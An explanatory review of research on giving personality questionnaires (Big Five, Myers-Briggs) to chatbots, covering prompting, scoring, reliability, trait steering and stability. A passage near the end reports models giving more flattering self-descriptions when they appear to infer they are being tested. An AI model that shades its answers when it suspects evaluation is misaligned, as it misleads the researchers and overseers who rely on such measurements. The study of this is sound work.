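To give a chatbot a Big Five questionnaire, researchers have to put each statement into a prompt, choose how to get a rating from the response, and decide whether to include the chatbot's earlier answers in the prompt. Each of these choices can affect the score. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) covers the procedure in the most detail and applies it to 18 models. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

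### From statement to prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues used two questionnaires. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each trait. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44, with wording close to plain adjectives, as in "I see myself as someone who is talkative."

Each prompt began with an instruction to answer in a way that matched a short biography, such as one about someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. The rest of the prompt contained an introductory phrase such as "Thinking about the statement", the questionnaire item, and a request to rate it from 1 to 5, with a label for each number.

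The Machine Personality Inventory, an earlier attempt, has a simpler prompt. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues took items from the same public pool as the IPIP-NEO and rewrote them as statements about "you", such as "You feel comfortable around people." The model chooses from five lettered options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The basic prompt assigns no character, so the model answers as whatever persona it adopts by default.

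### Reading off the rating

A base model may not answer the question at all, so researchers can instead compare the probabilities it gives to the permitted answers. Serapio-García and colleagues did this for Google's PaLM models, recording whichever of the five numbers the model gave the highest probability. For models whose probabilities they couldn't get, they used software that restricted the output to one of the permitted answers.

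*Look at the Text* (2024) describes option probabilities as a sensible choice for older models that followed instructions poorly. With an instruction-tuned chatbot, they can be misleading. If a chatbot would normally begin its reply with "As an AI", but gives the number 4 a probability of 3 percent and the other numbers even less, the method records a 4, although a user would almost never see that answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote, and found that the two often did not match. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt.

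The alternative is to let the chatbot write its answer and extract the rating from the text. Jung, Lutz and colleagues did this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) for questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, using firmly worded instructions so that the models would refuse less often. Serapio-García and colleagues chose restricted answers because these are easier to reproduce, but acknowledge that free text might give a more realistic picture of how a model behaves.

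### One item at a time or all at once

Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately, so no answer could influence another. This also avoided very long prompts, which models handle less well. *PTCBENCH* (2026) also presents items separately, and shuffles the five options because models can favour certain positions in a list.

Sending the whole questionnaire at once is cheaper, but the chatbot may not answer every item. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), a DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers to a 120-item questionnaire, and ChatGPT returned at most 101. The researchers split the questionnaire into groups of 20 items.

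In a third arrangement, the chatbot gets the items one by one but can still see the earlier questions and answers. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared this with asking each question separately in seven models. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the same 120 items with the options in three different orders. It gave the same answer all three times to 45 percent of the items when it saw them separately, and to 91 percent when it could see its earlier answers.

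That consistency could come from a more stable personality or from the model copying its earlier answers. To test this, Sandhan and colleagues falsified the record so that the model appeared to have chosen the middle option for every previous item. The models had originally picked that option two or three times in 120. With the false record, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo picked it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B picked it every time. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the GPT models' lower counts to an intrinsic personality, though a weaker tendency to copy would produce the same result.

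### From ratings to a score

In both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, a trait's score is the average of its item scores, after the scorer reverses the ratings of reverse-keyed items. Scores therefore run from 1 to 5. Here is an invented set of answers to four extraversion items, two of them reverse-keyed.

| Item | Keying | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party. | forward | 5 | 5 |
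| Feel comfortable around people. | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot. | reverse | 1 | 5 |
| Keep in the background. | reverse | 2 | 4 |

The average is 18/4 = 4.5, which is very extraverted. A model that answered 5 to everything would average 3.

The average alone can't distinguish that model from one that gives moderate answers throughout, so Jiang and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the item scores for a trait are spread. BART, a small older model, had an openness score of exactly 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.00. Equal numbers of 1s and 5s would produce those figures, and a model that always chose the same extreme option could easily get them. For comparison, 619,150 people who took a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO had an average standard deviation of about 1 on each trait.

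Jiang and colleagues tested six models and concluded that Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) were as consistent as people. Their figures support this for Alpaca, whose standard deviations ranged from 0.87 to 1.08. But GPT-3.5's ranged from 1.22 to 1.76, and its answers were more scattered than those of GPT-NeoX, a base model, on three of the five traits. A small spread alone isn't enough, as Jiang and colleagues point out, because a model that always chooses the middle option has no spread.

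### Cronbach's alpha

Psychologists usually measure consistency across many respondents, most often with Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₜ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the scores on item i, and σₜ² is the variance of respondents' total scores. If respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the totals vary much more than the scores on any single item, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. Alpha is negative when high scores on some items tend to go with low scores on others.

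Suppose the respondent in the table is one of three. The second scores 3, 3, 2 and 4 on the same items, after reversal, and the third scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. The item variances are 4, 1, 3 and 3, which add up to 11. The totals are 18, 12 and 6, with a variance of 36. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 11/36), or about 0.93.

A high alpha shows that the items rise and fall together, but not that they measure extraversion, or even that they measure only one thing. Alpha also grows with the length of the test. With 60 equally variable items, as many as the IPIP-NEO has for each trait, an average correlation of just 0.1 between items gives an alpha of 0.87.

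Alpha is also difficult to use with a chatbot because it needs respondents who differ from one another. A single model that always gives the same answers provides no variance to analyse. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual and leave alpha out, since nobody knows how to assemble a proper sample of models.

### Fifty biographies, 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues created their respondents by varying the prompt. They took 50 short biographies from a public collection of fictional profiles and combined each with five introductory phrases and five ways of asking for the rating. Each model completed all the tests once with each of the resulting 1,250 prompts (50 × 5 × 5). In the statistical analysis, the researchers treated these 1,250 sets of answers as if they came from 1,250 people.

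The researchers first checked reliability. For each trait, alpha and two related measures, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega, all had to be at least 0.70. Relying on a single measure can be misleading. For example, PaLM 62B, a base model, had an almost perfect omega on every trait but an alpha as low as −0.55.

They then checked validity in three ways:

- **Convergent validity** means that two tests of the same trait agree. The correlation between a trait's IPIP-NEO and BFI scores had to average at least 0.60.
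- **Discriminant validity** means that tests of different traits can be told apart. IPIP-NEO extraversion, for example, should correlate much more strongly with BFI extraversion than with BFI agreeableness. The difference had to average at least 0.40.
- **Criterion validity** means that a trait is related to other characteristics as it is in people. The correlations had to have the same direction as in human studies and be at least as strong.

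For the last check, the models also answered 11 tests taken from four established questionnaires. Two measured positive and negative emotions, which should be related to extraversion and neuroticism. Four measured physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility, which should be lower when agreeableness is high. Three measured how much the respondent valued achievement, conformity and security, for comparison with conscientiousness. Two measured how creative the respondent felt, for comparison with openness.

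### Results by training and size

The table gives results for 11 of the 18 models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models.

| Model | Type | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Average convergent correlation | Average difference from other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | instruction-tuned | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
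| Flan-PaLM 62B | instruction-tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | instruction-tuned | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | instruction-tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
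| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | instruction-tuned | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. All six base models failed, whatever their size, and Flan-PaLM 8B did far better than the much larger PaLM 62B. Among instruction-tuned models, bigger ones generally did better. But tuning doesn't guarantee even a reliable score, as the results for Mistral 7B Instruct show.

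GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why the researchers needed more than one check. Its answers were highly consistent and the two questionnaires agreed, but its scores for different traits were too closely related to pass the discriminant check. Seven models met the thresholds for reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity. Jung and colleagues count eight successful models, probably because they include Llama 2-Chat 13B, which had a good overall rating despite a difference of only 0.29.

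In the criterion tests, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. Instruction-tuned models did better on these tests too, but model size had a less consistent effect. For example, Llama 2-Chat 7B did better than the larger Llama 2-Chat models on the link between conscientiousness and achievement.

The traits remained less distinct than the Big Five are in people. In GPT-4o, a trait's score on one questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.42, ignoring sign, with the *other* four traits on the second questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues also ran an exploratory factor analysis, which groups items whose answers vary together. In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a little over 72 percent of items fell into the group expected from human data. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which had passed the main checks, fewer than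 45 percent did. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) likewise found that models prompted to play different personalities did not show the clear separation into five factors seen in people.

### Whose scores are these?

In a study of 1,250 people, a high alpha reflects differences between those people. Here, GPT-4o gave all 1,250 sets of answers, and the differences between them came from the prompts. The study therefore shows that one model's answers vary coherently when researchers give it different characters to play. Every prompt included a biography, so the results don't show whether the model has a personality when it isn't playing a character.

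Playing characters coherently is still an ability that the base models lacked. Some biographies make the task easy by naming a trait outright. One character is "usually very shy", and another says people notice how organized they are. But many contain only hobbies, jobs and family details, and the model has to answer hundreds of questions in a way that fits them. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms that help a model understand language and follow instructions also help it do this. A model could learn from its training text that kind people are rarely described as violent, and then reproduce the human link between agreeableness and low aggression.

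The 1,250 respondents were also based on only 50 characters, each appearing 25 times with slightly different wording. Jung and colleagues note that the results could depend on which characters the researchers chose. The journal abstract limits its claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), omits that limit and says chatbots' personality "can be reliably tested".

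### Setting a trait to one of nine levels

If a biography can change a model's score unintentionally, a prompt written for that purpose should be able to change it too. To write such prompts, Serapio-García and colleagues expanded Lewis Goldberg's pairs of opposite adjectives for the Big Five, such as silent and talkative, into a list of 104 adjectives and added qualifiers to create nine levels. For extraversion, a character is "extremely silent" at level 1, "a bit silent" at level 4, neither silent nor talkative at level 5, and "extremely talkative" at level 9. The other extraversion adjectives change in the same way.

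In one experiment, the researchers changed a single trait at a time. They combined nine levels of each of the five traits with the 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts. Twelve instruction-tuned models then answered the IPIP-NEO under every prompt. In 11 of them, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that a higher level always gave a higher score.

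The size of the change varied much more. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, nearly the whole scale. Its average change across the five traits was 3.67 points, compared with 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a version of Flan-PaLM trained on more text, the traits a prompt didn't target stayed fairly stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat.

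The second experiment set all five traits at once, each to either extremely high or extremely low. The 32 possible combinations, together with the biographies, made 1,600 prompts. This was harder for every model. GPT-4o's median agreeableness ranged from 1.88 to 4.32, compared with 1.07 to 4.66 in the single-trait experiment. Llama 2-Chat 70B could still move extraversion by 2.80 points, but openness by only 0.87.

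A model told that it is extremely talkative and outgoing should agree that it is the life of the party. These experiments are good evidence that larger models can follow a detailed description, including fine differences of degree, but little evidence of a lasting trait. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) have since examined how such prompts affect results on capability and safety tests.

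### What the characters post on social media

The validity checks compared questionnaires with other questionnaires, so the results could have agreed because of how a model fills in forms. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore gave the same 2,250 character descriptions to Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o, and asked them to write Facebook status updates about work, family, free time and other subjects. They aimed for 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million from each of the others. They then rated the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text.

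The posts often fitted the description. A character with extremely low conscientiousness woke from a four-hour nap to play video games, while one with extremely high conscientiousness went camping and couldn't stop thinking about work. Characters low in neuroticism used words like "happy" and "relaxing", and those high in neuroticism used "hate" and "depressed". For each model, the average rank correlation between the requested levels and the program's ratings was between 0.68 and 0.82. The weakest single correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM.

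The questionnaire scores also predicted the ratings of the posts, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. The higher figure doesn't mean that chatbots describe themselves more accurately than people do, because the same list of adjectives shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Many of the characters were also deliberately extreme, which tends to raise a correlation.

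Some posts repeated wording from the prompt, although Serapio-García and colleagues had hoped the task would discourage this. One character described as extremely spontaneous wrote, "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous". The researchers also noticed that characters with very low openness expressed conservative political views, and suggested that the training data might link the two. A simpler explanation is that the low-openness prompt included the words "extremely socially conservative".

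Jiang and colleagues used human judges instead of a program. They had GPT-3.5 write a description of, for example, a very extraverted person, then put that description in the prompt and asked how it would react if a friend were late to a party full of strangers. The extraverted character introduced itself to the other guests, and the introverted one looked for a quiet corner. Fifty people compared such answers with ones written without any personality instructions. About 90 percent recognised raised or lowered extraversion, but only 45 percent recognised lowered conscientiousness, slightly fewer than expected from guessing.

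## The Big Five profiles chatbots get and how far they shift

A chatbot's default persona usually scores as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable on Big Five tests. Körner, Osterholz and Egloff compared chatbots' scores with people's in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026), they questioned 70 people and seven models in German, and each model answered ten times. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemini 2.5, Phi-3 and Orca 2. The models' self-ratings were higher than the people's for conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

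The models and people also wrote about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten human raters read these texts and gave the models higher scores than the people on every trait, especially emotional stability, so the profile appears in written answers as well as on rating scales. But the raters correctly identified whether a person or a chatbot had written a text 83 percent of the time, and their opinions of chatbots may have affected their ratings.

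*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports the size of the difference for three OpenAI models. Each model took the Big Five Inventory 20 times, and the human figures come from a 2003 study. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Trait | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 4.69 | 4.68 | 4.58 |
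| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.69 | 4.12 | 4.06 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.78 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.24 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

GPT-5 scores 1.14 points above the human average on conscientiousness, or about 1.6 human standard deviations. It scores about one standard deviation above average on openness, about one below on neuroticism, and almost exactly average on extraversion. The standard deviations for people, which range from 0.66 to 0.90 points depending on the trait, measure how much individuals differ. Those for the models, which range from 0.11 to 0.39, measure how much a single model's score varies between runs, so they don't show that chatbots are more alike than people are.

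Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) found a much less calm profile. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* reports the results of giving 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian. Nearly all the models scored high for neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older test, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna scoring lowest. The same test has a "lie scale", meant to catch people who present themselves as implausibly good, and 18 of the 22 models had raised scores on it. The two results are hard to reconcile, because a respondent trying to look good would normally deny being neurotic. The language or format of the test may have played a part. A chatbot's emotional stability score seems to depend partly on which questionnaire it gets.

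### Why training would produce this profile

The human raters whose preferences shape a chatbot's training probably favour patient, thorough and polite answers over careless or irritable ones. After enough of this training, the model by default writes like someone who sympathizes with others' feelings, finishes tasks properly and stays calm when insulted. Big Five questionnaires cover these qualities, so a model that answers them in the same voice will score high on agreeableness and conscientiousness and low on neuroticism.

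The other two traits fit this account fairly well. An assistant has to discuss abstract ideas with anyone who raises them, which should increase its openness score. It doesn't have to be especially outgoing, and the extraversion scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 are close to the human average.

Indirect evidence about training supports the same conclusion. Base models failed Serapio-García and colleagues' reliability checks, and *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction tuning makes trait scores more stable. Fedorinina and colleagues also attribute the raised lie-scale scores to training for safe and considerate answers. When they asked the models to explain their ratings, many answered that they had no personal experience and had simulated an emotionally balanced person. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not describe how a model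 chose its ratings.

The training text could also contribute. People tend to describe themselves favourably, and a model that learned from their self-descriptions might do the same even without being taught to be pleasant. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after instruction tuning to separate the two influences, but this comparison is difficult when the base model answers inconsistently.

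### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers disagree about whether these profiles are stable, partly because they use the word for different things:

- **Across repeats:** the model gets the same score when it takes an identical test again.
- **Across wordings:** the score stays the same when the questions mean the same but their phrasing, order or layout changes.
- **Across situations:** the model describes the same character in another language, with another user or in a different kind of conversation.

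A personality trait in the ordinary sense requires all three kinds of stability. Someone who scores as agreeable only when a form lists the options in a certain order doesn't have an agreeable character. But a chatbot can easily have one kind of stability without another.

### Taking the same test again

Chatbots' scores shift least when the same test is repeated. GPT-5's scores had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.37 points over 20 runs, and the seven models in the Mainz study also gave much the same self-descriptions each time. Fedorinina and colleagues ran every questionnaire three times at each of four temperature settings. Scores on the BFI-2, a newer 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory, hardly changed, while anxiety and depression scores varied the most.

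They note that people's symptoms are also less stable than their personality traits. The resemblance may partly come from their measure, which divides the standard deviation by the average score. If a model's average depression score is close to zero, even a change of a point or two makes the result very large.

Studies don't fully agree on how temperature affects scores. In the tests of the three OpenAI models, changing the temperature affected how much the scores varied but barely affected their averages. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six models and found that neuroticism and extraversion shifted with temperature. Repeating a questionnaire at a temperature of zero is hardly a test of stable character, because even a model with nothing resembling a character will usually give the same ratings again.

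A longer gap between tests is a stricter check of whether a chatbot's profile is stable. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) reports limited stability over time in seven models that took personality tests twice, although their scores generally suggested consideration for others. Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent than GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Scimex's summary of the research, *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* Companies sometimes update a chatbot without changing its name, so a different score months later may come from a different model.

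### Rewording and negating the questions

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could alter the answers. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 693 questions from 39 psychological tests and asked models to reply yes or no. The small model Falcon-7B answered every question properly when the prompt ended in a colon and a line break, but none when a single space replaced the line break. GPT-4 was much less sensitive, but 12 percent of its answers changed when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon.

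Shu and colleagues also rewrote each statement to mean the opposite, either by adding a word such as "not" or by rephrasing it. A consistent respondent would answer yes to one version and no to the other, but ten of the 15 models tested this way did so about as often as chance would predict, or less often.

Most models did better when the researchers changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or "true or false". A good result on those checks can be misleading, because a model that agrees with everything gets a perfect score. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 60 percent on all four kinds of consistency (two for negation, one for the order of the options and one for their labels). Apart from the GPT models, no model tested had more than 13 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about today's large models.

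For *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2024) gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same questionnaire with three differently worded but equivalent instructions. Most of the resulting personality trait scores differed significantly. Reversing the order of the options changed the scores too. *Humanity in AI*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), also names option order as one of the main problems with such tests. Shu and colleagues may have found smaller effects because their questions had only two options, which gives a model fewer positions to favour than a five-point scale.

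### Two hundred and fifty question orders

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording and order on a larger scale, using more than two dozen models, including some with over 400 billion parameters. Most took the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of "dark" traits such as narcissism in 250 random orders. Each prompt contained one new question along with the earlier questions and answers. The temperature was zero in this experiment, so differences between runs came from the order of the questions.

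Larger models gave more consistent ratings, but even those above 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points per item. A model that rates an item 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages eight to ten items, so changes of this size would mostly cancel out unless they all went in the same direction.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". That is a strong conclusion to draw from changes that may be as small as one point in a tenth of the answers, and the study didn't measure how much people's ratings vary with question order. But the larger models may look steadier than they are, because their scores were more extreme than people's, and a model that nearly always chooses 5 has little room to vary.

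The researchers also tried several changes that might have made the answers steadier:

- **Showing earlier answers:** this made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent, much as Sandhan and colleagues found with GPT-4-Turbo. It made the 19 smaller models less consistent.
- **Using more suitable questions:** items such as "Is depressed, blue" may confuse a chatbot, so the researchers replaced them with descriptions of how a language model might behave, such as "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before.
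- **Reasoning before answering:** this generally increased the variation in GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models. The researchers ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at zero.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on many altered false-belief stories, where it made correct answers more reliable. A false-belief story usually has one right answer, which careful reasoning should reach from any starting point, but no fact settles whether a chatbot "is talkative". Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model writes a different justification on each run, which leads it to a different rating.

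They also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked and improved. In the four largest models, paraphrasing changed the answers more than reordering did. In the smaller models, neither had a clearly larger effect.

### English and Chinese

Changing the language of a questionnaire can change which character the model plays. *Cultural bias or universal traits?* (2026), a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. The researchers gave all five chatbots the BFI-2 in English and Chinese, and also gave Le Chat a French version, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026). Each chatbot took each of its versions 30 times.

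GPT-4o's average openness was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. This 0.71-point difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and the average person in the earlier table. DeepSeek-V3's openness, however, was higher in Chinese. If the Chinese translation made the statements harder to agree with, both models' scores should have fallen, so the translation can't be the whole explanation, although it may account for part of the change in each model.

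Researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o. *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* reports that the model's scores varied between languages. When the researchers asked it, in English, to answer as a native English speaker from each of five countries, its scores matched national stereotypes. These preliminary results suggest that a language can prompt the model to imitate the people it associates with that language. A score from an English test is then a poor guide to how the same chatbot would describe itself to a user in Beijing.

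### Different roles and different users

A direct instruction can change the profile even more. When Tosato and colleagues told models to answer as an antisocial person, their scores fell on desirable traits and rose on undesirable ones. But models playing a Buddhist monk were more consistent than those answering as an ordinary assistant, so a role doesn't necessarily make answers erratic.

In everyday use, a chatbot may also adapt to the person it talks to, particularly if it keeps a memory of past conversations. Fedorinina and colleagues asked 15 people who had used a chatbot for more than six months to complete 11 questionnaires and then have their chatbot do the same. Across 40 scales, the correlation between users' scores and their chatbots' scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.88.

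Much of the correlation could come from a pattern most people share rather than from a chatbot's resemblance to its own user. Most people score higher on some scales than on others. For example, they may report plenty of conscientiousness and few symptoms of depression. Any two ordinary profiles will therefore tend to correlate. A better test would check whether a chatbot's profile matches its own user's more closely than it matches those of the other 14 users.

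### More questions, more flattering answers

Even the number of questions can affect the profile. Salecha and colleagues (2024) varied how many Big Five items they put in one prompt. A long list of statements about feelings and habits is easier to recognize as a personality test than a single item about parties. As the number of items grew, the answers became more flattering, with higher extraversion and lower neuroticism, for example. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, as large as some of the differences between chatbots and people.

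Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It appeared in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 and was stronger in newer and larger models, according to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*.

A model's extraversion score might also rise because the model agrees more often as the list gets longer. To check this, Salecha and colleagues reversed the wording of the items so that the flattering answer was to disagree. If the models were only agreeing more often, their scores would now have become less flattering as the list grew. The shift towards flattering answers shrank but didn't disappear, so agreeing more often explains only part of it.

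Salecha and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models infer they are being evaluated. Another possibility is that the models try to stay consistent with their earlier pleasant answers, which accumulate over a longer list. Recent models often remark during evaluations that they may be in a test, so a questionnaire may record how they answer when they suspect a test rather than how they describe themselves in ordinary conversation.

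## Myers-Briggs types of chatbots

Like a Big Five questionnaire, a Myers-Briggs test scores the respondent on several scales, but it then turns each of its four scores into a letter.

| Pair | First letter describes someone who | Second letter describes someone who |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (E) or introversion (I) | gains energy from people and activity | gains energy from reflection and solitude |
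| Sensing (S) or intuition (N) | notices concrete facts and the present | notices patterns and future possibilities |
| Thinking (T) or feeling (F) | decides by logic and objective principles | decides by values and the effect on people |
| Judging (J) or perceiving (P) | likes structure and settled decisions | likes to stay flexible and keep options open |

*ChatGPT an ENFJ, Bard an ISTJ* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 16Personalities, a free website with 60 statements that respondents rate on a seven-point scale. Each of the four scores runs from 0 to 100. A score above 50 gives the letter E, N, T or J, and a score below 50 gives I, S, F or P. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) averaged 59 for extraversion, 54 for intuition, 46 for thinking and 70 for judging, which makes it an ENFJ.

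Studies of chatbots often use 16Personalities or the open-source Open Extended Jungian Type Scales (OEJTS) as free substitutes for the official Myers-Briggs test. Both have the same four pairs as the official test but their own questions, so a type from one test may not match a type from another.

### Letters or scales

Critics of the test object mainly to the letters. Most people score near the middle of each scale, so the dividing line separates many who are nearly alike. Someone who scores 51 on extraversion gets the same letter as someone who scores 95, but a different letter from someone who scores 49. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reports that only 47 percent of people got the same four letters when retested after five weeks. The review adds that cutting the scales into categories makes the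 test less predictive, and that Big Five questionnaires predict life outcomes better.

Some researchers who give the test to chatbots defend it. Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, argue that it is easy to use, that people value its insights, and that researchers can treat its four dimensions as continuous scales like the Big Five. Using continuous scales answers the objection to the letters but means giving them up. Pan and Zeng (2023), in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, call the test pseudo-science but think it can still serve as a rough indicator, as it does for companies that use it in hiring, though its popularity with employers is weak evidence that it works.

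### Which types chatbots get

Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues at TU Dortmund gave ChatGPT a free 60-item online test ten times (*The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT*, 2024). Heston and Gillette gave four chatbots the OEJTS 15 times each (*Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, 2025).

| Model and date | Study | Test | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 2023 | Huang and colleagues | 16Personalities | ENFJ |
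| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), March 2023 version | Rutinowski and colleagues | 60-item online test | ENFJ on average |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Pan and Zeng | 93 two-option questions | ENTJ |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), April 2024 | Heston and Gillette | OEJTS | ENTJ in 7 of 15 runs |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Huang and colleagues | 16Personalities | ENFJ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Pan and Zeng | 93 two-option questions | INTJ |
| Bard (Google), 2023 | Huang and colleagues | 16Personalities | ISTJ |
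| ERNIE Bot (Baidu), 2023 | Huang and colleagues | 16Personalities | ISTJ |
| Claude 3 Opus, April 2024 | Heston and Gillette | OEJTS | INTJ in all 15 runs |
| Grok, April 2024 | Heston and Gillette | OEJTS | INFJ in 8 of 15 runs |

The studies disagree about whether ChatGPT is a thinking or a feeling type. They disagree about this for GPT-4 too, and also about whether GPT-4 is extraverted or introverted. OpenAI updated ChatGPT during this period, which may explain part of the disagreement. The choice of test probably matters too, because both ENFJ results for ChatGPT come from 60-item tests with a seven-point scale, and both ENTJ results come from other tests.

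Refusals also affected the results. Heston and Gillette left out GPT-4 because it kept answering that it had no emotions or personality. Pan and Zeng dropped the questions GPT-4 refused, and their counts for it add up to 80 of the 93 questions. Six of the missing answers are on the extraversion scale, where GPT-4 gave 5 extraverted answers and 10 introverted ones. If all six had been extraverted, its first letter would have been E.

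The table leaves out Heston and Gillette's fourth chatbot, Gemini Advanced, because its reported results contradict each other. The paper lists it as INFJ in 9 of 15 runs but as a sensing type in 60 percent of runs, which leaves at most six runs for INFJ or any other intuitive (N) type.

Claude was perfectly consistent in Heston and Gillette's study and nearly so in an undated blog post, *every ai is intj*, which reports that it scored as INTJ in 99 of 100 runs of the OEJTS. But Heston and Gillette also gave their four chatbots a Big Five test, and its extraversion scores conflict with their OEJTS results. Claude, an introvert in every run of the OEJTS, had the highest average extraversion of the four, at 73.5. ChatGPT, the only one that was more often an extravert than an introvert on the OEJTS, scored 51.2.

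### When a score is close to 50

Suppose a chatbot's extraversion score averages 52 across runs, with a standard deviation of 5, and the line between introvert and extravert is 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chatbot will be typed as an introvert in about 34 percent of runs.

If all four scales are like this and vary independently, the chatbot would get its most common type in about 18 percent of runs (0.655^4). Two runs would agree on all four letters about 9 percent of the time. If the averages were 60 and the spread were the same, the chatbot would get its most common type in about 91 percent of runs.

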